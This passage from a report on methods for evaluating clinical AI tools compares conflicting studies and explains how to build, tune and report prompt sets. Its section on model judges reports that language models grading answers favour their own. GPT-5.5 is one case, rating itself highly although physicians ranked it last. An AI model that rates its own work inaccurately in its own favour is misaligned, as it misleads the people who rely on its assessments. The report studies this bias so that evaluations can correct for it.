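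The second complaint is that the authors did not disclose a conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said on X that they had asked for access to its API to power a competing medical AI product at their own institution, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the institution and the journal require. He declined to comment further. The paper was submitted on 1 December 2025, but that does not settle the matter without the date of the alleged request. If the allegation were true, readers would have reason to examine the authors' choices of queries and criteria more closely, though the clinicians who graded the answers did not know which system had written them.

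UpToDate criticised the sample and objected that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. The second objection applies to both studies, since the graders in each relied on their own judgment rather than an agreed answer.

Spichak also asked outside researchers for their views. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT thought the real queries were the most convincing part, but said that overall ratings would favour the general models because they are more fluent. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, said he gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because of its layout, which is the opposite of the NYU Langone result on clarity.

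OpenEvidence had a larger role in the Real-POCQi study. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, but it helped to design the data collection, supplied the queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The authors fixed the analysis plan in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which until the analysis was finished. Those precautions protect the analysis but not the choice of questions or the recruitment of graders.

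### What differed between the studies

| Difference | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study | Which way it could push the result | Can the published data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | Users of an internal GPT | Users of OpenEvidence | In each study, towards the type of tool the users had chosen | Partly, because both studies also used HealthBench |
| Types of question | 100 sampled queries, probably with some writing tasks | No follow-ups, documentation, translation or summaries | Towards OpenEvidence in Real-POCQi | Only for the types that remain |
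| Model versions | General models from February 2026, with older clinical answers on the public tests | All from June 2026 | Against OpenEvidence on the earlier public tests | No, since OpenEvidence gives no version number |
| Interface | Browser for clinical tools, API for general models | API for all four | Probably against the clinical tools in the first study | No |
| Grading criteria | Four scores for each answer, including clarity | Preferences between two answers, including source quality and verifiability | Clarity hurt OpenEvidence, and the criteria about sources helped it | Partly, by comparing the criteria that both studies used |
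| Graders | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty | Towards the tastes of one small group, or of the few who volunteered | Partly, by comparing users with non-users in Real-POCQi |
| Data release | Rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers, ratings and analysis code | Neither, but errors are harder to find in the first study | Not applicable |
| Company involvement | OpenEvidence alleges a competing interest | OpenEvidence supplied queries, ran the survey and paid graders | Against OpenEvidence in the first study if the allegation is true, and towards it in the second | No |

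The first row matters because clinicians choose different tools for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many clinicians do the same, OpenEvidence's logs would contain mostly lookups, and a hospital's GPT logs would contain a larger share of open-ended problems. Each study would then measure which tool is best for the questions people already bring to one type of tool, not for clinicians' questions in general.

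The source of the queries cannot explain the whole reversal. Vishwanath and colleagues found the general models ahead on HealthBench, while Feng and colleagues found OpenEvidence ahead on 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was smaller on those questions than on its own users' queries (14.1 points against 24.7), which suggests that its users' queries favor it, but the uncertainty intervals of the two leads overlap. The remaining explanations for the HealthBench reversal are the grading, the interface and changes to the products.

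Changes to the general models also can't explain the opposite rankings for one pair, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It had the highest score on the NYU Langone queries, but physicians in the Real-POCQi study preferred OpenEvidence to it in 40.6% of comparisons on accuracy, and its average win difference was slightly negative. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but this can't be checked because it has no version numbers. Bruce reported that the company released three new models for clinicians in September, so the product has changed since June.

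The two studies' most similar criteria are correctness and completeness. Their correctness results were fairly close, with OpenEvidence about level with the general models in one study and moderately preferred in the other. The results conflict more on completeness. Physicians in the Real-POCQi study gave OpenEvidence a win difference of 30.9 points, while NYU Langone's graders often complained that its answers were incomplete. This conflict could come from how graders were matched to questions, because a cardiologist and a generalist may expect different things from an answer about heart failure. No published data can test this explanation, since the NYU Langone graders saw questions from every field.

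A third group, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), found that the ranking can reverse within one study. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, they tested ten systems on Chinese-language cases. OpenEvidence came seventh on 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question, and first on 365 laboratory reports from which the system had to work out the problem. Both sets of cases had the same grader and scoring method. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.19, but with only ten systems the interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73. The sets also differ in case length and in what the rubrics reward, so the type of question may not be the only cause of the reversal.

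### NOHARM and the effect of a shared prompt

A *Nature Medicine* reviewer asked the authors to discuss a study in which clinical tools had beaten general models. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), a different group from the MedArena team, have since revised and enlarged that study in *First, do NOHARM*. The study uses 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Each case has 10 variants that change details but not the right advice.

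Physicians rated 4,249 actions on these cases, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model judge then checks which of these actions an answer recommends. In one case, a woman with melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose with extra medication, which the example presents as the weaker answer.

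The score is an F1 that weights errors by severity, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one. Across the main models, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Four clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest error rates, and as a group they scored higher than the four best general models. The clinical tools also lost less accuracy than the general models on the variants.

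In one condition, each system received only the case. In the other two, it also received instructions to give a complete plan in about 200 or 500 words. These instructions raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools'. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clinical tools already have system prompts written for medical advice. Using the same prompt for every system is therefore not neutral. The clinical tools led under all three conditions, but the instructions narrowed their lead.

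In Real-POCQi, the general models received little beyond the question itself. In NOHARM, that condition suited them least and the clinical tools best, so some of OpenEvidence's lead may come from the absence of instructions. Testing this would require new answers from the general models under a physician-oriented prompt and new ratings from physicians.

The NOHARM team tested several clinical products by hand on the 100 original cases, and each one that it also tested through an API scored lower by hand. The manual tests took place a few weeks earlier, so product updates could explain part of the difference. Still, the lower manual scores support the objection that browser entry put the clinical tools at a disadvantage in the *Nature Medicine* study. Feng and colleagues chose API access for OpenEvidence partly because copying text from a web page can damage its formatting or cut it short.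 Such damage would lower clarity scores more than correctness scores, which is the pattern in the NYU Langone graders' scores.

The NOHARM score is biased towards long, explicit answers, because the judge often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. The team checked this by adding a penalty for length, which barely changed the ranking. Three authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind, but an interest in general models would more likely have pushed the result the other way.

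NOHARM also included a randomised trial with 101 physicians. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations from the model and still scored lower than the best models working alone. A tool that ranks first when tested alone may therefore not lead to the best care. Spichak quotes several researchers who say almost no evidence connects any of these products to patients' outcomes.

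### Model judges that favour their own answers

Each general model in the *Nature Medicine* study was also on the panel that graded the HealthBench answers, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate were not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that kind of overlap matters. Eight models answered the 620 Real-POCQi questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from 1 (best) to 8, without knowing which model had written which.

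A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compare two ranks for the same answer:

answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model's own judge)

A positive value means the model placed its own answer higher than the others did. Every judge had a positive value, and the average was 1.22 places. The table's second and third columns are calculated from the published bias and win rates. The last column shows how much more generously each model scored its own answers on a rubric from 0 to 5.

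| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Answer rank bias | Extra rubric points for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
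| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers second on average, while the other judges ranked them near the middle. It places fourth across all eight judges, but falls to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, when each model's rankings of its own answers are excluded. Claude Opus 5 is first either way. Self-preference therefore matters most for models that are close together and for evaluations that use a single judge.

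Hiding model names, as most evaluations do, gives little protection against bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Removing the rubric did not reduce the bias. The judges may be responding to a familiar style. They also favoured long answers, ranking an answer twice as long as usual about 1.3 places higher.

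Physicians had not yet finished reviewing these answers, so the comparison is only between models. A model could rank its own answer correctly while the other seven judges get it wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if that happened for all eight models.

Self-preference probably affected the *Nature Medicine* study's HealthBench scores less than these ranks suggest. HealthBench judges mark criteria one by one and do not rank answers, and the last column of the table shows that self-preference in rubric scores was inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers more harshly than the other judges did. When three judges decide by majority vote, one biased judge can change the verdict on a criterion only if the other two disagree.

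Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians had ranked it last. The average Kendall's tau between its rankings and the physicians' was −0.20, compared with 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining the three judges did not help, and the panel's tau was −0.07.

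The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best of the four. A preference for general models among model judges is therefore unlikely to be the main reason OpenEvidence trailed on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study. The older version of the product and the browser interface are more plausible causes, but separating them would require a new comparison that runs both sets of queries through the same interface with the same graders.

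## How to build a set of evaluation prompts

Settling the dispute over OpenEvidence would require a new prompt set, and many of the choices made in building it could favour one of the products. If evaluators make those choices in a fixed order, before any scores exist, their preferences have fewer ways to affect the result.

### The claim and the source of queries

The evaluator first writes down the claim that the scores should support, including whose work it concerns. For example, "Physicians in this hospital get more correct answers to treatment questions from model A than from model B" specifies the users, the kind of work and the measure, whereas "Model A is the best medical model" doesn't help the evaluator decide which queries to collect. *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a reporting guideline for language models in health care, also requires authors to state the task, the target population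 and the healthcare context.

The claim then determines where the queries come from. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reviewed 246 radiology studies and found that 41.5% used real hospital data as test cases, 40.2% used public data and 17.9% used generated data. A claim about one hospital needs queries from that hospital, while public exam questions can support a claim about medical knowledge. Invented cases are useful for emergencies too rare to appear often in logs. Logged queries also depend on the tool clinicians were using, as the NYU Langone and Real-POCQi queries did, so it is better to combine logs from several tools or to have clinicians write down their questions before they choose a tool.

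Permission to use the data also needs checking at this stage. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used public diagnostic cases. The set considered first, hospital cases derived from the large patient-record database MIMIC, was ruled out because the rules forbid sending such data to external APIs.

### Removing identifying details and duplicates

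Real queries often contain names, dates and record numbers. Here is an invented one:

> Mrs Okafor, MRN 4471902, 67F, saw Dr Lim 14/3, started apixaban 5 bd for AF. eGFR 24 on 2/4, wt 58 kg. change dose?

The right dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, depends on age, weight and kidney function, so nobody could answer the question without those details. The evaluator can remove the names and the record number and turn the two dates into an interval:

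> 67F started apixaban 5 bd for AF. eGFR 24 nineteen days later, wt 58 kg. change dose?

This version keeps the doctor's shorthand, which a language model might tidy up if asked to anonymise the text. Software that deletes names can also delete the "Graves" in Graves' disease, so a clinician should read both versions and confirm that the correct answer is the same for both.

A log may hold dozens of near-copies of one question after a ward changes its protocol, and these add little information. The evaluator should remove the copies before dividing the cases, because the test is no longer independent if one copy is used to tune templates and another to test them. The evaluator should also record how many copies there were, since the counts show how common each question is. Similarity software can suggest duplicates, but a person has to confirm them because the software may match questions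 that differ only by a negation.

### Sampling, writing templates and fixing the plan

The evaluator then draws a sample stratified by use-case category and specialty. With five categories and 20 specialties, 500 cases split evenly give 100 per category but only five for each combination of category and specialty. A hundred cases may be enough to separate models that perform very differently, but five are too few to rank models.

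Several templates are needed because a single one may happen to suit one model. People who would use the model at work can write them, as health professionals did for Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, and a language model can write more. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write an average of more than 200 versions of the instructions per task for 25 non-medical tasks. Human checkers accepted 90% of them on one group of tasks and 84% on the other. Leaving the faulty versions in barely changed the ranking of models (Kendall's tau was at least 0.95), so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That holds when a faulty template is one of 200, but in a set of four it makes up a quarter of the average, so someone should read every template in a small set.

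The last step before running the evaluation is to fix the analysis plan, which names the main comparison, the weights, the grader, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals. Without a plan, an evaluator with three ways to treat refusals, two possible graders and two sets of weights has 12 analyses to choose from. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* specified its main comparison in advance, between a standard prompt and one with extra instructions for the same model and case.

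### Inherited templates in Medmarks

Many evaluators reuse existing prompt templates. Warner and colleagues did so wherever they could for *Medmarks*. When a test had no prompt of its own, they took one from HELM or the EleutherAI LM Eval Harness, two widely used testing frameworks. Reusing templates makes new scores easier to compare with older ones and gives evaluators less room to choose wording that suits a favoured model.

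Templates taken from earlier benchmarks also keep their faults, such as the sample reply "Correct answer is B" that Lasik and colleagues found in an existing benchmark. Whether *Medmarks* added a request to think step by step depended on whether someone had specified an output format for the test years earlier. Every model got the same prompt on a given test, but models that reason only when told to may have had an advantage on some tests and not on others.

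### One shared template, each model's own best, or many

Evaluators disagree about whether every model should get the same template. In the invented scores below, three models answer the same cases under four templates, and each way of choosing templates ranks a different model first.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 84 | 80 |
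| B | 78 | 88 | 72 | 74 | 88 | 78 |
| C | 82 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 82 |

Model A wins if the evaluator uses only template 1, model B wins on best scores, and model C wins on average.

*A shared template* shows how models compare when nobody adapts the prompt to them. This comparison suits a hospital that wants to replace the model behind software with a fixed prompt. HELM's designers also chose simple, generic prompts because they did not want models to need "model-specific incantations", a phrase that Aali and colleagues quote.

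A shared template may suit one model better than the rest, especially if someone tuned it on that model. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studied prompts for classifying text, including spotting toxic comments. Four tuned prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group of examples where it had been weakest. None of the gains carried over to GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse. Shared instructions can also put clinical tools at a disadvantage, as they did in NOHARM.

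Using the same prompt template for every model distorts comparisons less when the models' scores are far apart. In *MÖVE*, rewording the prompts changed a typical model's overall score by only about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores.

*Each model's own best template* shows what a team could get from each model after adapting the prompt to it. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that companies choosing a model should compare models this way, because they will tune the prompt anyway. The study used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions for five models on eight datasets. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning was 0.23, so models' ranks before tuning were a poor guide to their ranks afterwards. However, the models dated from 2024. Each was also tuned only once per dataset, so some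 of the changes in rank may come from chance variation in the tuning.

Prompt tuning also affects newer models unequally. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had scored higher before tuning, and the best optimiser differed from model to model. The right template can also depend on the task. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested three models on 36 clinical cases. More elaborate prompts helped the models choose relevant diagnostic tests but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other four tasks. An evaluator who tunes prompts may therefore have to do so separately for every model in every use-case category.

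Money is a minor obstacle, since Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on their most expensive tuning run. Fairness is harder to ensure, because a developer can put more effort into prompts for its own model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, where contributors can choose their own prompts. When the researchers gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst or default ones, they could put any model first, including the one that had been last. They call this an upper bound on the effect, since no contributor controls its rivals' prompts. But a model with its best prompt also moved up when the others kept their defaults. Giving every model the same number of candidate templates and the same tuning cases removes much of this advantage.

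*The distribution of scores over many templates* shows what performance to expect when the wording is unknown, such as when clinicians write their own instructions. The average can be far below the best score. On a rhyming task, two older models, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B, both scored 0.74 with their best templates but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 across templates. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average to developers describing a new model and the best template to teams building one application.

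A model's average score across templates depends on who wrote them. Adding three clumsy templates that nobody would use can change which model ranks first, and the average may not match a model's score on any prompt that people send. Evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting templates from intended users and publishing each template's scores next to the average.

For a public ranking, several shared templates usually work best, because readers will use prompts the evaluator cannot foresee. For a hospital that will build one prompt into its software, tuning a prompt for each model with equal effort works better. The same grid of scores can be used to rank models by a single template or by their average across templates, but ranking them fairly by their best templates requires additional cases.

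### Tuning and test cases

An evaluator who tries many templates on the same cases will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. Suppose 20 templates each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests them all on the same 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of four points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, because some cases are easier than others for every template, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The overestimate is larger for models tested with more templates.

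Marchenko and Somov used a bootstrap, which redraws the test cases many times, to measure how much the best of many prompts would gain by chance. The best of 36 prompts for spotting toxic comments raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group by 1.9 points. Chance alone would have produced a gain of 2.7 points even if no prompt was better than the original. On another of their three benchmarks, the gain exceeded what chance would produce.

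Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to choose it, results were one to three points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of that difference is a real advantage of the better prompts, because the reference gives almost equal weight to every shortlisted prompt. Choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half is a more direct comparison. This lowered the reported accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points, though some of that drop may come from choosing on fewer questions.

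The evaluator should first set aside the cases for tuning prompts and never use them for the final scores. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) checked its prompts on a small separate set, then used the final prompts unchanged for every model. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* also calls for separate prompt-engineering and test data, divided by patient so that notes about the same person don't end up in both sets.

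Even if the optimiser has no access to the test cases, the results can be biased if a later choice uses the test scores. Aali and colleagues kept the test cases out of optimisation, but their best-prompt ranking used each model's highest score on those cases, which slightly inflates the results.

Even with separate cases, the choice of a best template is unreliable. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 templates for each of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (a general exam). They ranked the templates for three small open models on five random samples of questions, then repeated this with smaller samples. The table shows the results for samples of 200. The correlation is the average Spearman correlation between the template rankings from two samples.

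| Model and test | Correlation | Samples won by the most frequent winner | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 2 of 5 | 4 |

No template ranked first on all five samples for any model. Mistral had a different best template on every MMLU sample. Even when the correlation was 0.91, three different templates ranked first, because the same templates did badly on every sample but the best of the good ones varied.

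The choice between two nearly equal templates has little effect on accuracy. It matters more for reproducibility, because another team that repeats the tuning will probably publish a different "best" template. The choice can also change the ranking of top models when their scores are close.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the template with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for variation between samples. They tested this by choosing a template on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. Across the 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, the method scored higher than choosing by average in six, lower in four and the same in eight. This is weak evidence that the penalty helps. Adding tuning cases is a more reliable way to choose a template, and if two templates are still tied, the evaluator can keep the simpler one.

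### Private and public query sets

Other researchers can check a public query set for mistakes in the answer key, rerun the models and test new models on it. But developers can also train on it, by accident or on purpose. Eight of the *Medmarks* datasets come with training questions, which Warner and colleagues released in a form ready for training models. As a demonstration, they trained a small model on three of the datasets. They did not train on the test questions, but training on questions from the same source can still raise a model's score without making it much better at clinical work. Models with web search may also find a published question and its answer during the test.

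Private queries avoid much of this, and hospitals often cannot publish real ones anyway. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, as with the unreleased NYU Langone queries (the Real-POCQi set is public). Warner and colleagues used only fully open datasets because others cannot repeat all of MedHELM, some of whose datasets are private. Private sets also leak. A commercial provider receives every query that an evaluator sends to its model, so the contract should forbid storing the queries or training on them. A developer who can submit a model repeatedly and see its score each time can tune it towards the hidden questions without reading them.

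Holding out part of the set is a compromise between publishing all of it and publishing none. Suppose an evaluator publishes 700 of 1,000 queries and keeps 300 hidden. If a model scores 92% on the public queries and 86% on the hidden ones, the six-point drop exceeds its margin of error of about 4.4 points. Contamination is a likely explanation if other models score the same on both parts, but if they all drop by six points too, the hidden queries are probably just harder.

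The evaluator can also collect new queries each year, rank the models on them and then publish the queries. Scores from different years are not directly comparable, so the evaluator can keep about 100 hidden cases in both years' sets to link the scores. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden file before the test lets others confirm later that nobody changed it. Some datasets give access to researchers who sign a data agreement, but the terms may rule out commercial models, as MIMIC's did.

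### A worked design for a hospital

A hypothetical hospital wants to compare three models on drafting discharge summaries and answering physicians' treatment questions. It can buy a different model for each task, so it plans to rank the models separately for each one, with no overall score.

Physicians will phrase their treatment questions in many ways, so the hospital averages scores over four shared templates written by its own clinicians. It takes questions from the logs of three tools, removes identifying details and duplicates, and samples 440 in proportion to each specialty's share, with at least 20 from each specialty. It uses 40 of these only to catch faulty templates and the other 400 as the test. For each question, a clinician writes an answer key that lists acceptable and dangerous actions. An answer passes if it recommends an acceptable action and no dangerous one, and a refusal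 fails.

The discharge software will use one fixed prompt, so this evaluation uses the best template for each model. The hospital selects 260 stays, each from a different patient, and sets 60 aside for tuning. On those 60, it tests each model with six templates, including the hospital's default. Each summary gets a rubric score between 0 and 1. If the difference between two templates' scores on the same stay has a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error for the average difference over 60 stays is 0.038. The hospital therefore keeps the default unless another template's average score is at least 0.04 higher.

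| Stage | Cases | Templates | Runs | Prompts for three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment questions, template check | 40 | 4 | 1 | 480 |
| Treatment questions, test | 400 | 4 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Treatment questions, repeats | 100 of the 400 | 4 | 2 more | 2,400 |
| Discharge summaries, tuning | 60 | 6 | 1 | 1,080 |
| Discharge summaries, test | 200 | Default and own best | 1 | Up to 1,200 |
| Discharge summaries, repeats | 50 of the 200 | Own best | 2 more | 300 |

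The total is at most 10,260 prompts. The four-term variance formula shows why the main test needs only one run. Suppose the variances for the gap between two models on the treatment questions are 0.05 for cases, 0.0002 for templates, 0.04 for their interaction and 0.06 for runs. With 400 cases, four templates and one run, the margin of error on the gap is 3.0 points. Running everything twice would reduce it only to 2.9, while using the same 1,600 prompts per model to run a single template four times would raise it to 4.2. The repeats on 100 questions are for measuring repeatability.

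For the summaries, the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about 2.1 points with 200 stays, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.15. The hospital also reports the scores under the default template, so readers can see how much of any lead came from tuning.

A model from a fourth developer grades all the answers, so no model grades its own. To check the grading model, two physicians each grade the three models' summaries of 50 stays without knowing which model wrote each one. At 12 minutes each, these 300 gradings take 60 hours in total.

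The hospital writes its decision rules before sending the first test prompt. It excludes any model that omits an allergy or a current blood thinner from more than four of the 200 summaries, regardless of the model's average score. For each job, it then buys the leading remaining model if the lead is still significant after Holm's correction for the three pairwise comparisons. Otherwise, it buys the cheapest model that does not differ significantly from the leader.

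## What to report so that others can repeat the evaluation

Another team can check a published evaluation by sending the same prompts to the same models, or by reanalysing the stored replies and grades. Rerunning gets harder with time because developers change and withdraw models, while reanalysis stays possible as long as the files exist. The table lists what a report needs to include for both, and what readers cannot check if an item is missing.

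| Item | What readers cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Full text of every template | Whether the wording, a sample reply or the answer format favoured some models |
| System prompt | Whether all models had the same background instructions |
| Case identifiers and sampling seed | Which cases the models answered, and whether chance selected them |
| Exclusions for each model, with reasons | Whether dropped cases or refusals changed the ranking |
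| Model version and access dates | Which model wrote the answers |
| Interface (browser, API or own server) | Whether the product added instructions or memory of its own |
| Search tools | Whether a model looked up the answer, or the test question itself |
| Temperature, token limits and other settings | Whether replies ran out of space, or one model ran in a weaker mode |
| Number of runs and how the evaluator combined them | Whether a lead is larger than the variation between runs |
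| Judge model and grading prompt | Whether a change in scores comes from the models or the grader |
| Grade for every case | Whether the gap between two models is significant |

The identifiers let another team use the same cases, while the seed lets it confirm that software made the selection.

The rule for combining runs can change a score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each run, and the evaluator runs every question five times. The same replies would score about 60% if the evaluator averages the runs, 68% if the majority answer counts, and 99% if a question counts as correct when at least one of the five answers is right.

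Readers also need each model's grade on every case to compare two models with McNemar's test. Suppose one model gets 450 of 500 questions right and another gets 440. If the first model got the same 440 right plus ten more, the exact p-value is 0.002. If instead 55 questions were answered correctly only by the first model and 45 only by the second, the p-value is 0.37.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

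Replies vary at temperature 0 mainly because of the rounding differences Suzuki identified between server batches, which slightly shift the model's probabilities. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

A language model can give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting, it got 80 different replies. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in batch size, which alter how the software divides its sums and therefore the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control.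 The article also shows that the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's processing units finish, a common explanation, is not the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

These shifts matter most when a model gives its top answers similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several chips, batch sizes and models, and found that they were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives option B a probability of 0.95 will keep choosing B, but one that gives B 0.41 and C 0.40 may switch to C.

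The shifts are more likely to affect long replies. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a one-letter answer would almost never change, but about 18% of 2,000-token replies would contain at least one change. Everything after the changed token can then differ too, although the final answer may stay the same.

Accuracy can therefore vary at temperature 0, but usually by less than the largest published figures. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight non-medical tasks and found that accuracy varied between runs by up to 15%, the maximum across all the models and tasks. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs of a programming task, but it produced the same number of valid test cases every time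 for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size removes the variation, as in Suzuki's test on his own server, but it slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's. The report should also name the chip and software version, because changing either can still change the results.

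Users of commercial APIs do not have this option. Fixing a random seed does not solve the problem either, because the probabilities behind the random draws can still change. These evaluators can only run the prompts several times and publish the variation.

### Silent updates and hidden prompts

Developers also replace models without changing their public names. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that a product labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of three versions, dated May, August and November 2024. Chen and colleagues, cited in *PromptResponse*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A report that named only "GPT-4" would not show which version was tested.

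Many APIs let evaluators request a dated version of a model, which keeps the model fixed until the developer withdraws that version. Browser products rarely offer this choice. Park and colleagues explain that a chatbot's website may also use a hidden system prompt and a memory of the user's earlier sessions, and that the company can change both without notice. Two evaluators who type the same question on the same day may therefore send the model different text.

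Earlier questions in the same chat can affect later answers, so *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) requires authors to state whether they used separate sessions. It also requires them to report the city and country, because available models and local medical recommendations can differ by location.

Authors cannot report a product's version if the company does not disclose it. The completed checklist in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, from a study of five chatbots, lists Copilot as "version not specified". OpenEvidence has no public version numbers either. For such products, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends reporting the exact dates of use and any changes the company announced during the study, keeping full transcripts, and stating that the company did not guarantee a stable version.

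Conclusions should be limited to the systems and period tested. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its results as the output of public websites during a set period, not as a permanent ranking of the models behind them.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Three guidelines cover most evaluations of clinical language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers any healthcare study that develops, tunes or evaluates a model. CHART, the *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), applies to studies of chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice. MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues updated in November 2025, is a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy.

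| Item | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of prompts | No | Yes | Representative prompts, and all of them if feasible |
| How the authors developed the prompts | Yes | Yes, including who wrote them | Yes, including interim versions |
| System prompt | Not named | Not named | Yes, when known |
| Temperature and similar settings | Yes | Only for new or modified models | Yes |
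| Number of runs | Not named | Not named | Yes, with the rule for combining them |
| Date of use | For closed models | Yes, with the place | For proprietary models |
| Every reply | No | Yes | No |
| Identifiers or seed for sampled cases | No | No | No |
| Scores under other wordings | No | No | No |

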